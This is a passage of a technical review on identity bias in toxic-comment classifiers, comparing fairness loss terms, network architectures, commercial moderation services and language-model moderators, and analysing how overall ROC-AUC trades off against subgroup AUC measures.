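On the misogynous tweets, SOC lost its advantage on the templates when its word list omitted the two most important words. The entropy term improved all three subgroup measures without lowering F1. Its F1 of 0.83 on the hateful tweets is less impressive, because 88% of the test tweets were hateful and a classifier that flagged everything would score about the same. On Italian tweets, every BERT version had a Subgroup AUC below 0.50 on the templates, so none could separate hateful sentences from harmless ones.

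The entropy term encourages the network to combine "gay" with the words around it, which may help it to recognise "That's so gay" as an insult. The term does not require "That's so straight" to have a similar score. But a network can spread its attention evenly and still learn that comments containing "gay" are usually toxic, since attention weights do not determine how each word affects the final score.

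### Adversarial removal of identity

Adversarial training tries to remove identity from the network's internal representation of a comment. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict from that representation which identity the comment mentions. The adversary minimises J(identity), while the classifier minimises

J(toxicity) − λ·J(identity).

The multi-task loss of Vaidya and colleagues adds the identity loss, whereas this one subtracts it, so the classifier's loss falls when identity becomes harder to detect. If the adversary's probability for the correct identity falls from 0.9 to 0.5, its loss rises from 0.11 to 0.69, and with λ = 1 the classifier's loss falls by 0.59.

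If the removal succeeded completely, "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" would have the same representation and so the same score. Scores for ordinary comments would also become less accurate. They could no longer depend on identity, so comments that mention gay or lesbian people would have the same average score as all others, even though they are toxic more than twice as often. Training the adversary only on harmless comments avoids this problem. The aim is then close to that of MinDiff, which matches the scores of harmless comments.

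Complete removal is also hard to achieve. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* found that a newly trained classifier could still recover the writer's race, gender or age from the representation, even after the adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance. Liu and Avci call adversarial removal unstable and argue that it lowers performance on the main task, but they did not test it in their experiments.

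### Missed attacks

Many comments are recognisable as attacks only because of the group they mention, so a classifier that ignores identity words can miss them. Garg and colleagues compared CLP at λ = 5 with plain training on toxic comments that contain identity words. CLP missed 83 comments that the plain network caught, and caught only 20 that the plain network missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 might not be toxic if they mentioned a different group. The other 56 should be toxic whichever group they mention, so a better classifier could catch them without treating groups differently.

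*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found a similar imbalance in models trained on comments with swapped identities. Replacing one identity with another in harmless templates changed these models' scores less than it changed the original model's. In toxic templates, it mostly changed them more.

One reply is to choose a weaker penalty, since CLP with λ = 0.05 narrowed the gaps in both kinds of error. Another is to let people decide when an identity word matters. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, asked annotators to highlight the words that made a post hateful or offensive, which could include identity words. They then added a loss term,

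J − λ·Σ gᵢ·ln(aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the network's attention to word i and gᵢ is the target derived from the highlighting. For harmless posts, the target is equal attention to every word. The network therefore learns to attend to "gay" in an insult but not to single it out in a harmless post.

The data set contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Overall AUC measures how well the network distinguishes hateful, offensive and normal posts. The other columns show power means over ten target groups, with hateful and offensive posts both counted as toxic.

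| Network | Overall AUC | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent with attention | 0.795 | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 |
| Same, with highlighted words | 0.805 | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 |
| BERT | 0.843 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| Same, with highlighted words | 0.851 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |

With BERT, every measure improved, including BNSP AUC, so there is no sign that the model missed more attacks. With the recurrent network, BPSN AUC fell by 0.026, although Mathew and colleagues state that highlighting reduced bias on all metrics. The main obstacle is the cost of annotation, since Civil Comments has no highlighting.

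### Recent tests

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) retested several of these methods on Civil Comments. Adding swapped copies of comments to BERT's training data reduced the average score change caused by swapping black and white identity words from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points. But the gap in false-positive rates between the two groups grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the gap in false-negative rates from 10.0 to 18.5. Error rates can become less equal even when scores depend very little on the identity word, because comments about the two groups also differ in their other words.

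The entropy term reduced the differences in false-negative rates for gender and religion but slightly increased them for race. Accuracy changed by no more than one point.

Penalties on how much of a prediction is attributed to identity words did better. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of measuring attribution and chose the penalty strength by a combination of accuracy and fairness on validation data. The penalties consistently reduced differences in false-negative rates, mostly with little or no loss of accuracy. An earlier study had found that such penalties could harm both accuracy and fairness, which Wang and colleagues attribute to choosing the penalty strength by accuracy alone. They excluded comments with slurs and did not report ROC-AUC, so the effects on both remain unknown.

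A low attribution score does not prove that a classifier is fair. Wang and colleagues found that attributions were less reliable for choosing the fairest of several models than swapping identity words in validation comments and measuring the change in score. Penalising attention to identity words also made attention less reliable for identifying biased predictions, but masking the identity word and scoring the comment again still worked.

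Current language models can also make the opposite error by missing attacks on a particular group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) had four models classify 421 template sentences, each adapted to seven groups. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Stating in the prompt that hate speech includes attacks based on sex did not eliminate these differences.

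Wang and Song did not test any loss terms, but their results affect how a developer might use CLP. The correct label for their sentences is the same whichever group is named, so a swap penalty on toxic comments could raise the scores of attacks on women. A penalty restricted to harmless comments, meant to protect cases such as "That's so gay", would not directly target this error.

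## How much the network's architecture matters

Instead of changing the loss, a developer could keep ordinary cross-entropy and use a more capable network. If identity bias came mainly from a network's failure to use context, this should reduce it.

### Recurrent and convolutional networks

In *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection*, Kumar and Kumar (2021) trained 24 networks on the Jigsaw contest data with ordinary cross-entropy. Half were LSTMs and half were convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. They tried three sizes, with 64, 256 or 512 units per layer, and two kinds of pretrained embeddings, each either fixed or updated during training. Each cell gives overall AUC, then a bias measure (higher is better).

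| Network | FastText, fixed | FastText, trained | GloVe, fixed | GloVe, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 | 0.9592 / 0.9278 | 0.9615 / 0.9317 | 0.9577 / 0.9259 | 0.9622 / 0.9323 |
| LSTM, 256 | 0.9605 / 0.9303 | 0.9546 / 0.9253 | 0.9598 / 0.9296 | 0.9627 / 0.9325 |
| LSTM, 512 | 0.9612 / 0.9305 | 0.9627 / 0.9347 | 0.9611 / 0.9303 | 0.9634 / 0.9346 |
| CNN, 64 | 0.9549 / 0.9228 | 0.9601 / 0.9289 | 0.9518 / 0.9200 | 0.9605 / 0.9283 |
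| CNN, 256 | 0.9555 / 0.9237 | 0.9597 / 0.9275 | 0.9535 / 0.9190 | 0.9600 / 0.9271 |
| CNN, 512 | 0.9568 / 0.9267 | 0.9614 / 0.9296 | 0.9545 / 0.9228 | 0.9612 / 0.9293 |

The bias measure mostly rose with overall AUC. Kumar and Kumar caution that this may be partly because the measure includes overall AUC. The measure is probably the competition score, a quarter of which is overall AUC. If so, including overall AUC explains only a small part of the rise. Between the networks with the lowest and highest overall AUC, the bias measure rises by 0.0146, of which overall AUC directly accounts for 0.0029. The rest comes from the average of the three subgroup power means, which rises from 0.909 to 0.925.

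The paper gives a single result for each network, so many of the differences in the table may be due to chance. The LSTM with 256 units and trained FastText embeddings has an overall AUC about 0.007 below the smaller version and 0.008 below the larger one. The best LSTM beats the best CNN by only 0.002.

The better design, the LSTM, also helped only some groups. With 512 units and trained FastText embeddings, its Subgroup AUC was higher than the CNN's by 0.028 for comments that mention black people and by about 0.013 for those that mention Muslims or Jewish people, but was 0.863 for both networks for those that mention gay or lesbian people. In all four of the largest networks with trained embeddings, Subgroup AUC was about 0.10 lower for gay or lesbian people than for Christians.

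Kumar and Kumar then trained two of these networks to predict toxicity subtypes as well, such as threats and insults. The LSTM's overall AUC rose from 0.9627 to 0.9653 and its bias measure from 0.9347 to 0.9359. The CNN's overall AUC and bias measure both rose by 0.0014. BPSN AUC improved for six of the nine identities. If the bias measure is the competition score, which includes overall AUC, about half of the LSTM's 0.0012 gain comes from the rise in overall AUC. Vaidya and colleagues found no benefit from the same subtypes, and gains this small could again be due to chance.

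Morzhov did not describe a fairness term either, but reached higher competition scores. A bidirectional GRU with attention scored 0.9401 on the test data, only 0.0038 below BERT and 0.0059 below the combination of six networks. Two older designs, retrained for comparison, did much worse, with a CNN scoring 0.8288 and an LSTM 0.8710. But the weakest CNN in Kumar and Kumar's study scored 0.919, so most of the older CNN's deficit must come from details of its design or training rather than from its being convolutional.

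In cross-validation, Morzhov's GRU scored 0.9431, slightly above the 0.9407 that Vaidya's network reached with identity outputs and example weights. The two studies split the data differently and may not have used exactly the same measure. Even so, careful text cleaning and tuning may raise the score as much as a special loss does, so a fair test of a loss function requires a well-tuned baseline.

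### Attention in recurrent networks

In *Debunking Biases in Attention*, Chen, Naseem and Razzak (2023) compared LSTMs and GRUs without attention and with three kinds of attention. They used three data sets, including the Jigsaw comments, and searched for keywords to find comments about religion or gender. They measured bias as the gap in true-positive rates or in false-positive rates between these comments and a comparison set, whichever was larger.

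On the Jigsaw comments, one kind of attention cut the LSTM's gap for religion from 0.036 to 0.002, and another cut its gap for gender from 0.028 to 0.002. Across all data sets, attention narrowed the gap in about three quarters of the 36 comparisons, but only five differences were statistically significant. Accuracy usually fell. The learning rate was 50 times the highest that Kumar and Kumar tried, so the networks may have been poorly trained.

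In Vaidya's experiments, adding attention to a plain LSTM raised the generalised mean AUC by only 0.0006. Grouping all religions together can hide important differences between them. A classifier could score harmless comments about Muslims too high and those about Christians too low, and still show no gap for religion as a whole.

### BERT and other transformers

Duchêne and colleagues compared recurrent and convolutional networks with transformers, the family that includes BERT. They trained every network on the same 310,000 Civil Comments. They trained most of them with a cross-entropy loss that gives toxic comments extra weight, and tried four losses on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. The AUC column is an average over six kinds of toxicity, so it is not comparable with overall AUC elsewhere. The other columns show power means over identities.

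| Network | AUC, six labels | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet44 (convolutional) | 0.9660 | 0.8421 | 0.8493 | 0.9540 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.9754 | 0.8636 | 0.8758 | 0.9569 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9804 | 0.8762 | 0.8740 | 0.9644 |
| ALBERT | 0.9790 | 0.8674 | 0.8998 | 0.9513 |
| RoBERTa, weighted cross-entropy | 0.9809 | 0.8741 | 0.8982 | 0.9575 |
| RoBERTa, plain cross-entropy | 0.9813 | 0.8800 | 0.8901 | 0.9616 |
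| RoBERTa, focal loss | 0.9818 | 0.8807 | 0.9010 | 0.9597 |
| RoBERTa, weighted focal loss | 0.9809 | 0.8734 | 0.8920 | 0.9597 |

With the same loss, RoBERTa scored 0.022 higher than the LSTM on BPSN AUC and 0.011 higher on Subgroup AUC, so a better network can reduce false alarms about identity groups. But DistilBERT had a slightly lower BPSN AUC than the LSTM, despite a higher AUC in the first column. ALBERT did better than DistilBERT on BPSN AUC and worse on BNSP AUC, as expected of a network that gives lower scores to all identity comments. Every network did worst on much the same groups of comments, those that mention black, gay, Muslim or white people.

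Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies well. If q is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ·ln(q).

With γ = 2, a common choice, focal loss keeps 1% of the cross-entropy loss for a harmless comment that scores 0.1 and 36% for one that scores 0.6. Harmless comments that mention an identity but score high therefore count for more, even without identity labels. For RoBERTa, focal loss raised BPSN AUC by 0.011 and lowered BNSP AUC by 0.002. But when toxic comments also had extra weight, switching to focal loss lowered BPSN AUC by 0.006, so the first gain may be due to chance.

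Another approach changes the network's structure but not the toxicity loss. In *MAFIA*, Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024) added small layers called adapters to BERT. They trained separate adapters for gender, race, religion and profession on Wikipedia text with swapped identity words, then combined them in a toxicity classifier. On the Jigsaw data, the combined adapters improved the detection of attacks, raising average BNSP AUC from 0.92 to 0.95, but did not reduce false alarms, as BPSN AUC stayed at 0.86.

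### Commercial moderation services

Most sites buy a classifier instead of training one. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services in 2024 with more than five million queries. The table shows results on Civil Comments, with pinned AUC for four groups. Each group had equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, which avoids the main flaw of pinned AUC.

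| Service | False positives | False negatives | Black | LGBTQIA+ | Muslim | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Amazon and Perspective were much more accurate than the others, but both did noticeably worse on comments about LGBTQIA+ and black people than on comments about women. Google's service had a smaller gap only because it did badly on all three groups.

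A second test replaced identity words in otherwise identical sentences. On average, "gay" raised the toxicity score by 0.24 compared with the corresponding majority term, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test, even though its AUCs on Civil Comments were well below Amazon's.

Hartmann and colleagues also examined a sample of false positives from two other data sets. Neutral statements containing an identity word made up 15–27% of these errors for four of the services but 6% for Perspective, which Jigsaw had spent years correcting for this fault. Since four of the five providers do not disclose their model type, the audit cannot show whether the differences come from architecture, training data or loss function.

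### Language models as moderators

The recurrent networks are now mostly of historical interest. With Perspective closing, platforms are turning to large language models (Chance and Chang, *Policy Over Purpose*, 2026). A site can write its policy in a prompt and ask the model whether a comment breaks it. Some developers also offer guard models, which are language models fine-tuned for moderation.

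Language models with similar architectures can make opposite errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models and four guard models on items from seven safety benchmarks. Half the items were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, which is about the same size, flagged 10% and missed 54%.

Further training can greatly change how often a model flags harmless items or misses harmful ones, even if its architecture stays the same. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering flagged 17% of the harmless items and missed 21% of the harmful ones. The larger models did better overall, but gpt-5.4-mini still missed 19% of the harmful items.

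Some of the harmless items mention identity. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a sentence describing coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing, while Gemma-2-9B did not. Hu does not break down the error rates by group, so the rates do not show how much of the problem is identity bias.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) measured how readily language models call comments hateful, depending on the group targeted. All the models had a lower threshold for comments targeting Muslims, and most had one for comments targeting Jewish people. For comments targeting black people, the less capable models had a lower threshold, but the more capable ones generally had a higher one, which could lead them to miss more attacks. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that the more advanced GPT-4 Turbo associated certain topics with toxicity more strongly than other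 models did.

Fine-tuning a model for moderation does not reliably reduce identity bias. Chance and Chang compared four moderation systems with four general-purpose models on 300 posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, and neither type was consistently better. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. Almost every system's judgments matched those of community members no more often than chance on the slur against black people.

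### Reducing bias without a training loss

A site that prompts an already trained model cannot change the training loss, but it can change the prompt. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This improved detection of reclaimed use for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The prompt does not set the policy for WildGuard or Llama Guard 3, so the researchers could not correct them this way.

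The guard model ShieldGemma improved most. Its F1 for reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64 once its policy stated that reclaimed language is allowed. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model flagged less of everything and did not get better at telling the two apart. The larger fall for reclaimed posts might indicate slightly better separation, but a uniform shift in log-odds could also produce it, because such a shift moves scores near 1 less than scores in the middle. Comparing AUC before and after the change would help distinguish these explanations.

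If the site has access to the probabilities of the model's possible answers, it can also adjust the score. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant T, reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 in Hu's test. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best T was 9, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the comments, any of the AUC measures, or the decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

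Lowering the log-odds only for comments that mention an identity changes the ranking. Subtracting 1.10 from those log-odds has the same effect on the subgroup measures as the shift that an example weight of 3 would ideally produce. This correction requires a second classifier, or another prompt, to detect the identity.

Human review can catch some of the remaining errors. When Hu removed the half of the items that each model was least confident about, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17% on all items to 8% on the rest, but OLMo-2-7B's was still 25%. Reviewing only low-confidence items therefore misses many errors if a model is confidently wrong about harmless identity comments.

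A developer who can fine-tune a language model can change its loss function. ShieldGemma, for example, computes its score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so a developer could apply the loss terms for ordinary classifiers directly to that score. Neither Hu nor Chance and Chang tested this. The closest evidence is Google DeepMind's test of MinDiff on PaLM 2's internal activations. A site that only sends prompts to a commercial service usually cannot access those activations.

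## Whether overall ROC-AUC and subgroup fairness conflict

Lowering the scores of comments that mention an identity usually raises BPSN AUC and lowers BNSP AUC. Overall AUC includes both, along with the ranking of all other comments, so the effect of a correction on it depends on the weight of each part.

### How overall AUC splits into four parts

Suppose that a share t of the toxic comments in a test set and a share h of the harmless ones mention a given identity. Overall AUC is the share of toxic–harmless pairs in the right order. Each comment in a pair comes from either the subgroup or the background, which gives four kinds of pair, so

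overall AUC = (1 − t)(1 − h)· + (1 − t)h·(BPSN AUC) + t(1 − h)·(BNSP AUC) + th·(Subgroup AUC).

Vaidya and colleagues' counts for comments that mention black people, combined with an overall toxicity rate of 8%, give a t of 0.023 and an h of 0.008. The table compares the resulting weights with those for comments that mention Christians.

| Part of overall AUC | Weight, black | Weight, Christian |
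|---|---|---|
| Background AUC | 0.968 | 0.961 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |

Raising BPSN AUC and lowering BNSP AUC by the same amount reduces overall AUC only when comments that mention the group are toxic more often than average. The groups this applies to are mostly those with the most false alarms. The weight of BNSP AUC divided by that of BPSN AUC equals the odds of toxicity in the subgroup divided by the odds in the background. This ratio is 2.9 for comments that mention black people, so a correction that raises BPSN AUC by 0.10 and lowers BNSP AUC by 0.10 reduces overall AUC by 0.0015. For comments that mention Christians, the ratio is 0.7, and the same exchange would increase overall AUC by 0.0007.

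Incomplete identity labels make both weights too low, because an unlabelled comment that mentions black people counts as background. Using only the 405,130 labelled comments, the weights are about 0.036 for BPSN AUC and 0.071 for BNSP AUC, and the equal exchange lowers overall ROC-AUC by 0.0035. The true weights for the whole data set probably lie between the two sets of estimates, because Jigsaw favoured comments likely to mention an identity when choosing which to label.

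### What a correction costs an ideal classifier

If each comment's score equals the true chance that a comment like it is toxic, the ranking already has the highest possible overall AUC, so a correction that changes the ranking can lower overall AUC but not raise it. A small correction lowers it very little, however, because AUC is nearly flat around its maximum.

The table assumes an idealized classifier whose log-odds follow a normal distribution for each combination of label and group. Background AUC is 0.94, Subgroup AUC is 0.85, and the toxicity rates are those for comments that mention black people. The table shows the effect of lowering the log-odds of all these comments by the same amount.

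| Log-odds lowered by | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Change in overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.822 | 0.957 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.937 | −0.0001 |
| 1.1 | 0.910 | 0.904 | −0.0005 |
| 2.0 | 0.954 | 0.832 | −0.0018 |

An example weight of 3 would ideally produce a shift of 1.1. As the shift increases from 0 to 0.5, BPSN AUC gains more than twice as much as BNSP AUC loses. From 1.1 to 2.0, BPSN AUC gains 0.044 while BNSP AUC loses 0.072.

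The first row shows a low BPSN AUC and a high BNSP AUC, which is usually taken as a sign of identity bias, even though this classifier makes the best possible use of the text. The pattern arises partly because the group has a higher toxicity rate and partly because comments about the group are harder to classify. If those comments were as easy to classify as the background, BPSN AUC would rise to 0.89 and BNSP AUC to 0.97, but overall AUC would rise by only about 0.001.

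### Three training methods compared

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) measured the trade-off between overall ROC-AUC and subgroup fairness on 200,000 real comments from the Civil Comments dataset, with 160,000 used for training and 20,000 for testing. It compared three ways of training DistilBERT: plain training, training with weights inversely proportional to group size, and group DRO.

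| Measure | Plain | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC, white | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BPSN AUC, black | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
| BPSN AUC, gay or lesbian | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| BPSN AUC, Christian | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 |
| BNSP AUC, white | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| BNSP AUC, Christian | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.903 |

Both corrections raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities tested. They lowered BNSP AUC for all four identities with enough toxic comments to measure it: white, Christian, female and male. These changes and the drop in overall AUC were all statistically significant. Surana states that Subgroup AUC did not change, but gives figures only for plain training.

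Splitting overall AUC into its parts helps explain the drop. If 14.4% of the identity comments in the test set are toxic, as in Vaidya's count, and the four measured losses in BNSP AUC are typical of all identities, the exchange accounts for about 0.011 of the 0.014 that overall AUC lost with reweighting. It accounts for less than half of the loss with group DRO, so that network probably also became worse at ranking background comments.

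The experiment can't show how much the corrections hurt performance on comments about the groups that most need them. It has no BNSP AUC for comments that mention black, Muslim, Jewish or gay people, because each of these subgroups had fewer than 50 toxic test comments. The subgroups are small, with 146 comments mentioning black people, 129 mentioning gay or lesbian people and 83 mentioning Jewish people. The bootstrap confidence intervals also don't account for differences between training runs.

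The test of Group DRO was also weak. At the chosen step size, background comments still held 83% of the group weight, so training hardly concentrated on the identity groups.

### Calibration

AUC doesn't measure calibration, which matters to a site that interprets a score as a probability. Surana measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across 15 equal score ranges, weighted by the number of comments in each.

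| ECE | Plain | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| White | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| Black | 0.095 | 0.255 | 0.145 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.096 | 0.178 | 0.114 |
| Jewish | 0.144 | 0.185 | 0.129 |

A classifier trained the plain way looks well calibrated overall (ECE 0.013) because 91% of the test comments are background. Reweighting roughly tripled the calibration gap between background comments and comments that mention white or black people. Group DRO removed the differences between groups by making calibration poor for all of them.

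Small samples inflate some of these errors. If a range contains only five comments, the observed toxic share can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so it will rarely match the predicted probability even when calibration is perfect. The subgroup with the fewest comments, Jewish, has the largest error under plain training. Small samples cannot explain why the errors increase with reweighting, because Surana measured both methods on the same comments.

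Group DRO's overall ECE of 0.134 is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. With the same 15 ranges, the overall ECE can't exceed the size-weighted average of the groups' ECEs, which is about 0.12.

### Confident errors

With plain training, no harmless comment about white, Muslim or gay people scored above 0.99. With reweighting, 3.8%, 2.5% and 4.3% of them did, respectively, and with group DRO, 3.3%, 1.5% and 2.1% did. The comment "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" scored 0.68 with plain training, 0.99 with reweighting and 0.98 with group DRO. A site that automatically deletes only comments scoring above 0.99 would therefore delete more harmless identity comments with either method than with plain training. The counts are tiny, though, since 4.3% of the harmless comments about gay people is at most five comments.

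Reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments that mention white people from 0.214 to 0.129, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. Ideally, example weights would shift the scores uniformly. Overfitting is a likely cause of the uneven shift. Each harmless training comment that mentions white people counted at least 60 times as much as a harmless background comment, so the network may have memorised these comments and become overconfident on new ones.

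### Thresholds and abstention

The gains in BPSN AUC did little to equalise errors at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The error rate for comments that mention white people was 19.9 percentage points above the background rate with plain training, 21.7 with reweighting and 20.5 with group DRO. Reweighting narrowed the gap for comments that mention gay people from 16.5 to 12.6 points but widened it for those that mention black people from 16.7 to 22.8.

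Surana also tried a separate threshold for each identity with the plain network. The gap barely changed for comments about white people, from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and grew for comments about Muslims, from 9.3 to 11.2. Surana attributes this to confident errors, which no threshold can separate from real attacks. The Subgroup AUC of 0.763 for comments about white people supports this explanation, since the scores of toxic and harmless comments overlap enough to cause many errors at any threshold.

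Another option is abstention, in which the classifier leaves the comments it is least sure about to a moderator. With plain training, the error rate fell from 5.35% on all comments to 0.75% on the 70% the classifier was most confident about. The gap for comments about Muslims shrank from 9.3 to 3.7 points, but the gap for comments about white people was still 11.4 points. With group DRO, the error rate on the comments the classifier kept rose as it left more of the uncertain ones to moderators.

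Temperature scaling did not help any of the three networks. Group DRO raised the scores of most harmless comments, and temperature scaling was unlikely to correct this because dividing the log-odds by a constant leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Subtracting a constant from all log-odds would lower the scores without changing any AUC measure and might make abstention work again, but Surana did not test this. The paper recommends reweighting over group DRO.

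### Why some studies find no conflict

In other experiments, subgroup measures and overall AUC rose together. Vaidya and colleagues' multi-task network had a slightly higher overall AUC than its best baseline. Liu and Avci's attribution prior raised both overall AUC and AUC on identity comments, and using Mathew and colleagues' highlighted words with BERT improved every measure.

These results are compatible with Surana's. An ideal classifier is on the frontier, where no measure can rise unless another falls. Most real networks are below it, so overall ROC-AUC and subgroup fairness can both still improve.

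Some baselines are weak enough to leave room for improving both AUC and fairness. Liu and Avci's plain network had an overall AUC of 0.948 on Wikipedia comments, whereas Garg and colleagues reached about 0.96 with a similar network and no correction. The attribution prior may therefore have made up for a poorly trained baseline. In Kumar and Kumar's comparison, larger networks and better embeddings tended to raise both AUC and fairness without any fairness term. However, a weak baseline doesn't guarantee a joint gain. Surana's plain network was well below the 0.97 that recurrent networks reach when trained on all of Civil Comments, and both corrections still lowered its AUC.

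A network can achieve a better trade-off between overall ROC-AUC and subgroup fairness when it is given new information, which example weights do not provide. Vaidya's network learned from identity labels, and Mathew's from words that annotators had highlighted. Dixon and colleagues added passages containing harmless uses of identity words that the training data lacked, with almost no loss in overall AUC.

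A better text representation helps in a similar way. If a network learns to distinguish an insult from a harmless mention of the same group, Subgroup AUC rises, and both BPSN and BNSP AUC can rise with it. A gain in BPSN AUC with no change in Subgroup AUC, as in Surana's experiment, therefore suggests that the network has mainly moved the group's comments down the ranking.

An unchanged overall AUC is weak evidence that a bias correction does not make the classifier worse. For comments that mention black people, a 0.05 drop in BNSP AUC would lower overall AUC by only 0.0012, which is as large as the gain that Vaidya and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. A study has to report BNSP AUC to show that there is no conflict, and neither Vaidya's paper nor Liu and Avci's does.

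### Training for a range of compromises

A gap penalty of strength λ produces one compromise per training run, and its developer cannot know in advance what each value of λ will cost. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, train for all the compromises at once. A compromise is Pareto-optimal if neither objective can improve without making the other worse. The loss is

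α·(cross-entropy) + (1 − α)·(gap penalty),

where α = 1 means that only accuracy counts and α = 0 that only equality between groups counts. A second network, called a hypernetwork, learns to produce the toxicity classifier's weights for any α. The developer can then compare the results and choose.

Training BERT separately for five values of α would take about 500 minutes, while the hypernetwork needs about 260. The hypernetwork adjusts only the classifier's last layer, which keeps the problem small but prevents the network from learning a better representation of the text.

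The main test used 24,783 tweets and measured the gap between tweets in African American English and all others. This gap concerns the writer's dialect, not the identities a tweet mentions. Gupta and colleagues give results for three networks in a 2022 preprint of the work.

| Network | Goal | Overall accuracy | African American English | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Accuracy (α = 1) | 90.0% | 86.2% | 92.1% |
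| | Both (α = 0.5) | 88.7% | 86.9% | 89.7% |
| | Equality (α = 0) | 87.4% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| LSTM | Accuracy | 89.5% | 85.8% | 91.6% |
| | Both | 88.4% | 87.1% | 89.2% |
| | Equality | 87.3% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| BERT | Accuracy | 92.0% | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| | Both | 91.8% | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| | Equality | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% |

Each network loses some accuracy as the accuracy gap between groups narrows, but BERT trained for equality is both more accurate and more equal than the CNN trained for accuracy. Changing the network gained more than adjusting the trade-off within either one. Training BERT for equality lowered its overall accuracy by half a percentage point in the preprint and by 1.5 points in the published version, which averages five runs. In the published results for Civil Comments about men and women, the accuracy gap fell from 3.9 to 0.3 points and overall accuracy fell by 0.3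 points.

Training for equality improves accuracy on African American English mainly by flagging more tweets in the dialect. Only 302 of the 9,027 tweets in African American English are labeled harmless, so a classifier that flagged every tweet in the dialect would be 97% accurate. The preprint's test set contains about 1,800 of these tweets, of which about 60 are harmless. BERT trained for accuracy misclassifies about 214 of the 1,800, and even if it flagged every harmless one, most of its errors would be missed toxic tweets. Training for equality removes about 60 errors. The false-positive rate for the dialect also falls, from 13.3% to 8.8%, but that is a difference of about three tweets.

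The correction makes the network detect more abuse if the labels are right, but reproduce more of the annotators' mistakes if they wrongly labelled many of these tweets as toxic. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the risk of annotation bias but leave it to future work. They report accuracy rather than ROC-AUC, so their curves don't show how overall AUC trades off against BPSN or BNSP AUC.

The trade-off curve between ROC-AUC and fairness does not have to end at strict equality between groups. Balashankar and colleagues warn that equality constraints can reduce performance by different amounts for different groups when the data are skewed. In *To Spot Toxic Speech Online, Try AI*, Gallaga reports that Maria De-Arteaga, a co-author of the 2025 paper, believes high fairness and high accuracy are both achievable if designers consider the cultural context as well as the technical one, and that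 the algorithms may need continual updating.

### When the test labels are biased

Overall AUC measures how well a classifier's scores agree with annotators' labels. If annotators tend to label harmless comments about a group as toxic, a classifier that correctly gives those comments low scores has a lower AUC.

If a quarter of the roughly 3,380 toxic labels on comments that mention black people are wrong, a plain network might rank these 845 comments above 90% of harmless comments, and a better one above only 50%. Switching to the better network would lower measured overall AUC by 0.0023, even though it ranks comments better. That is more than four times the drop that the 1.1 shift caused for the ideal classifier.

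Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argue in *Unlocking Fairness* that such labels can create the supposed conflict between fairness and accuracy. If a label does not truly depend on group membership, a classifier that gives two groups different rates of positive predictions must be wrong about at least one of them. Making the rates equal can then improve accuracy.

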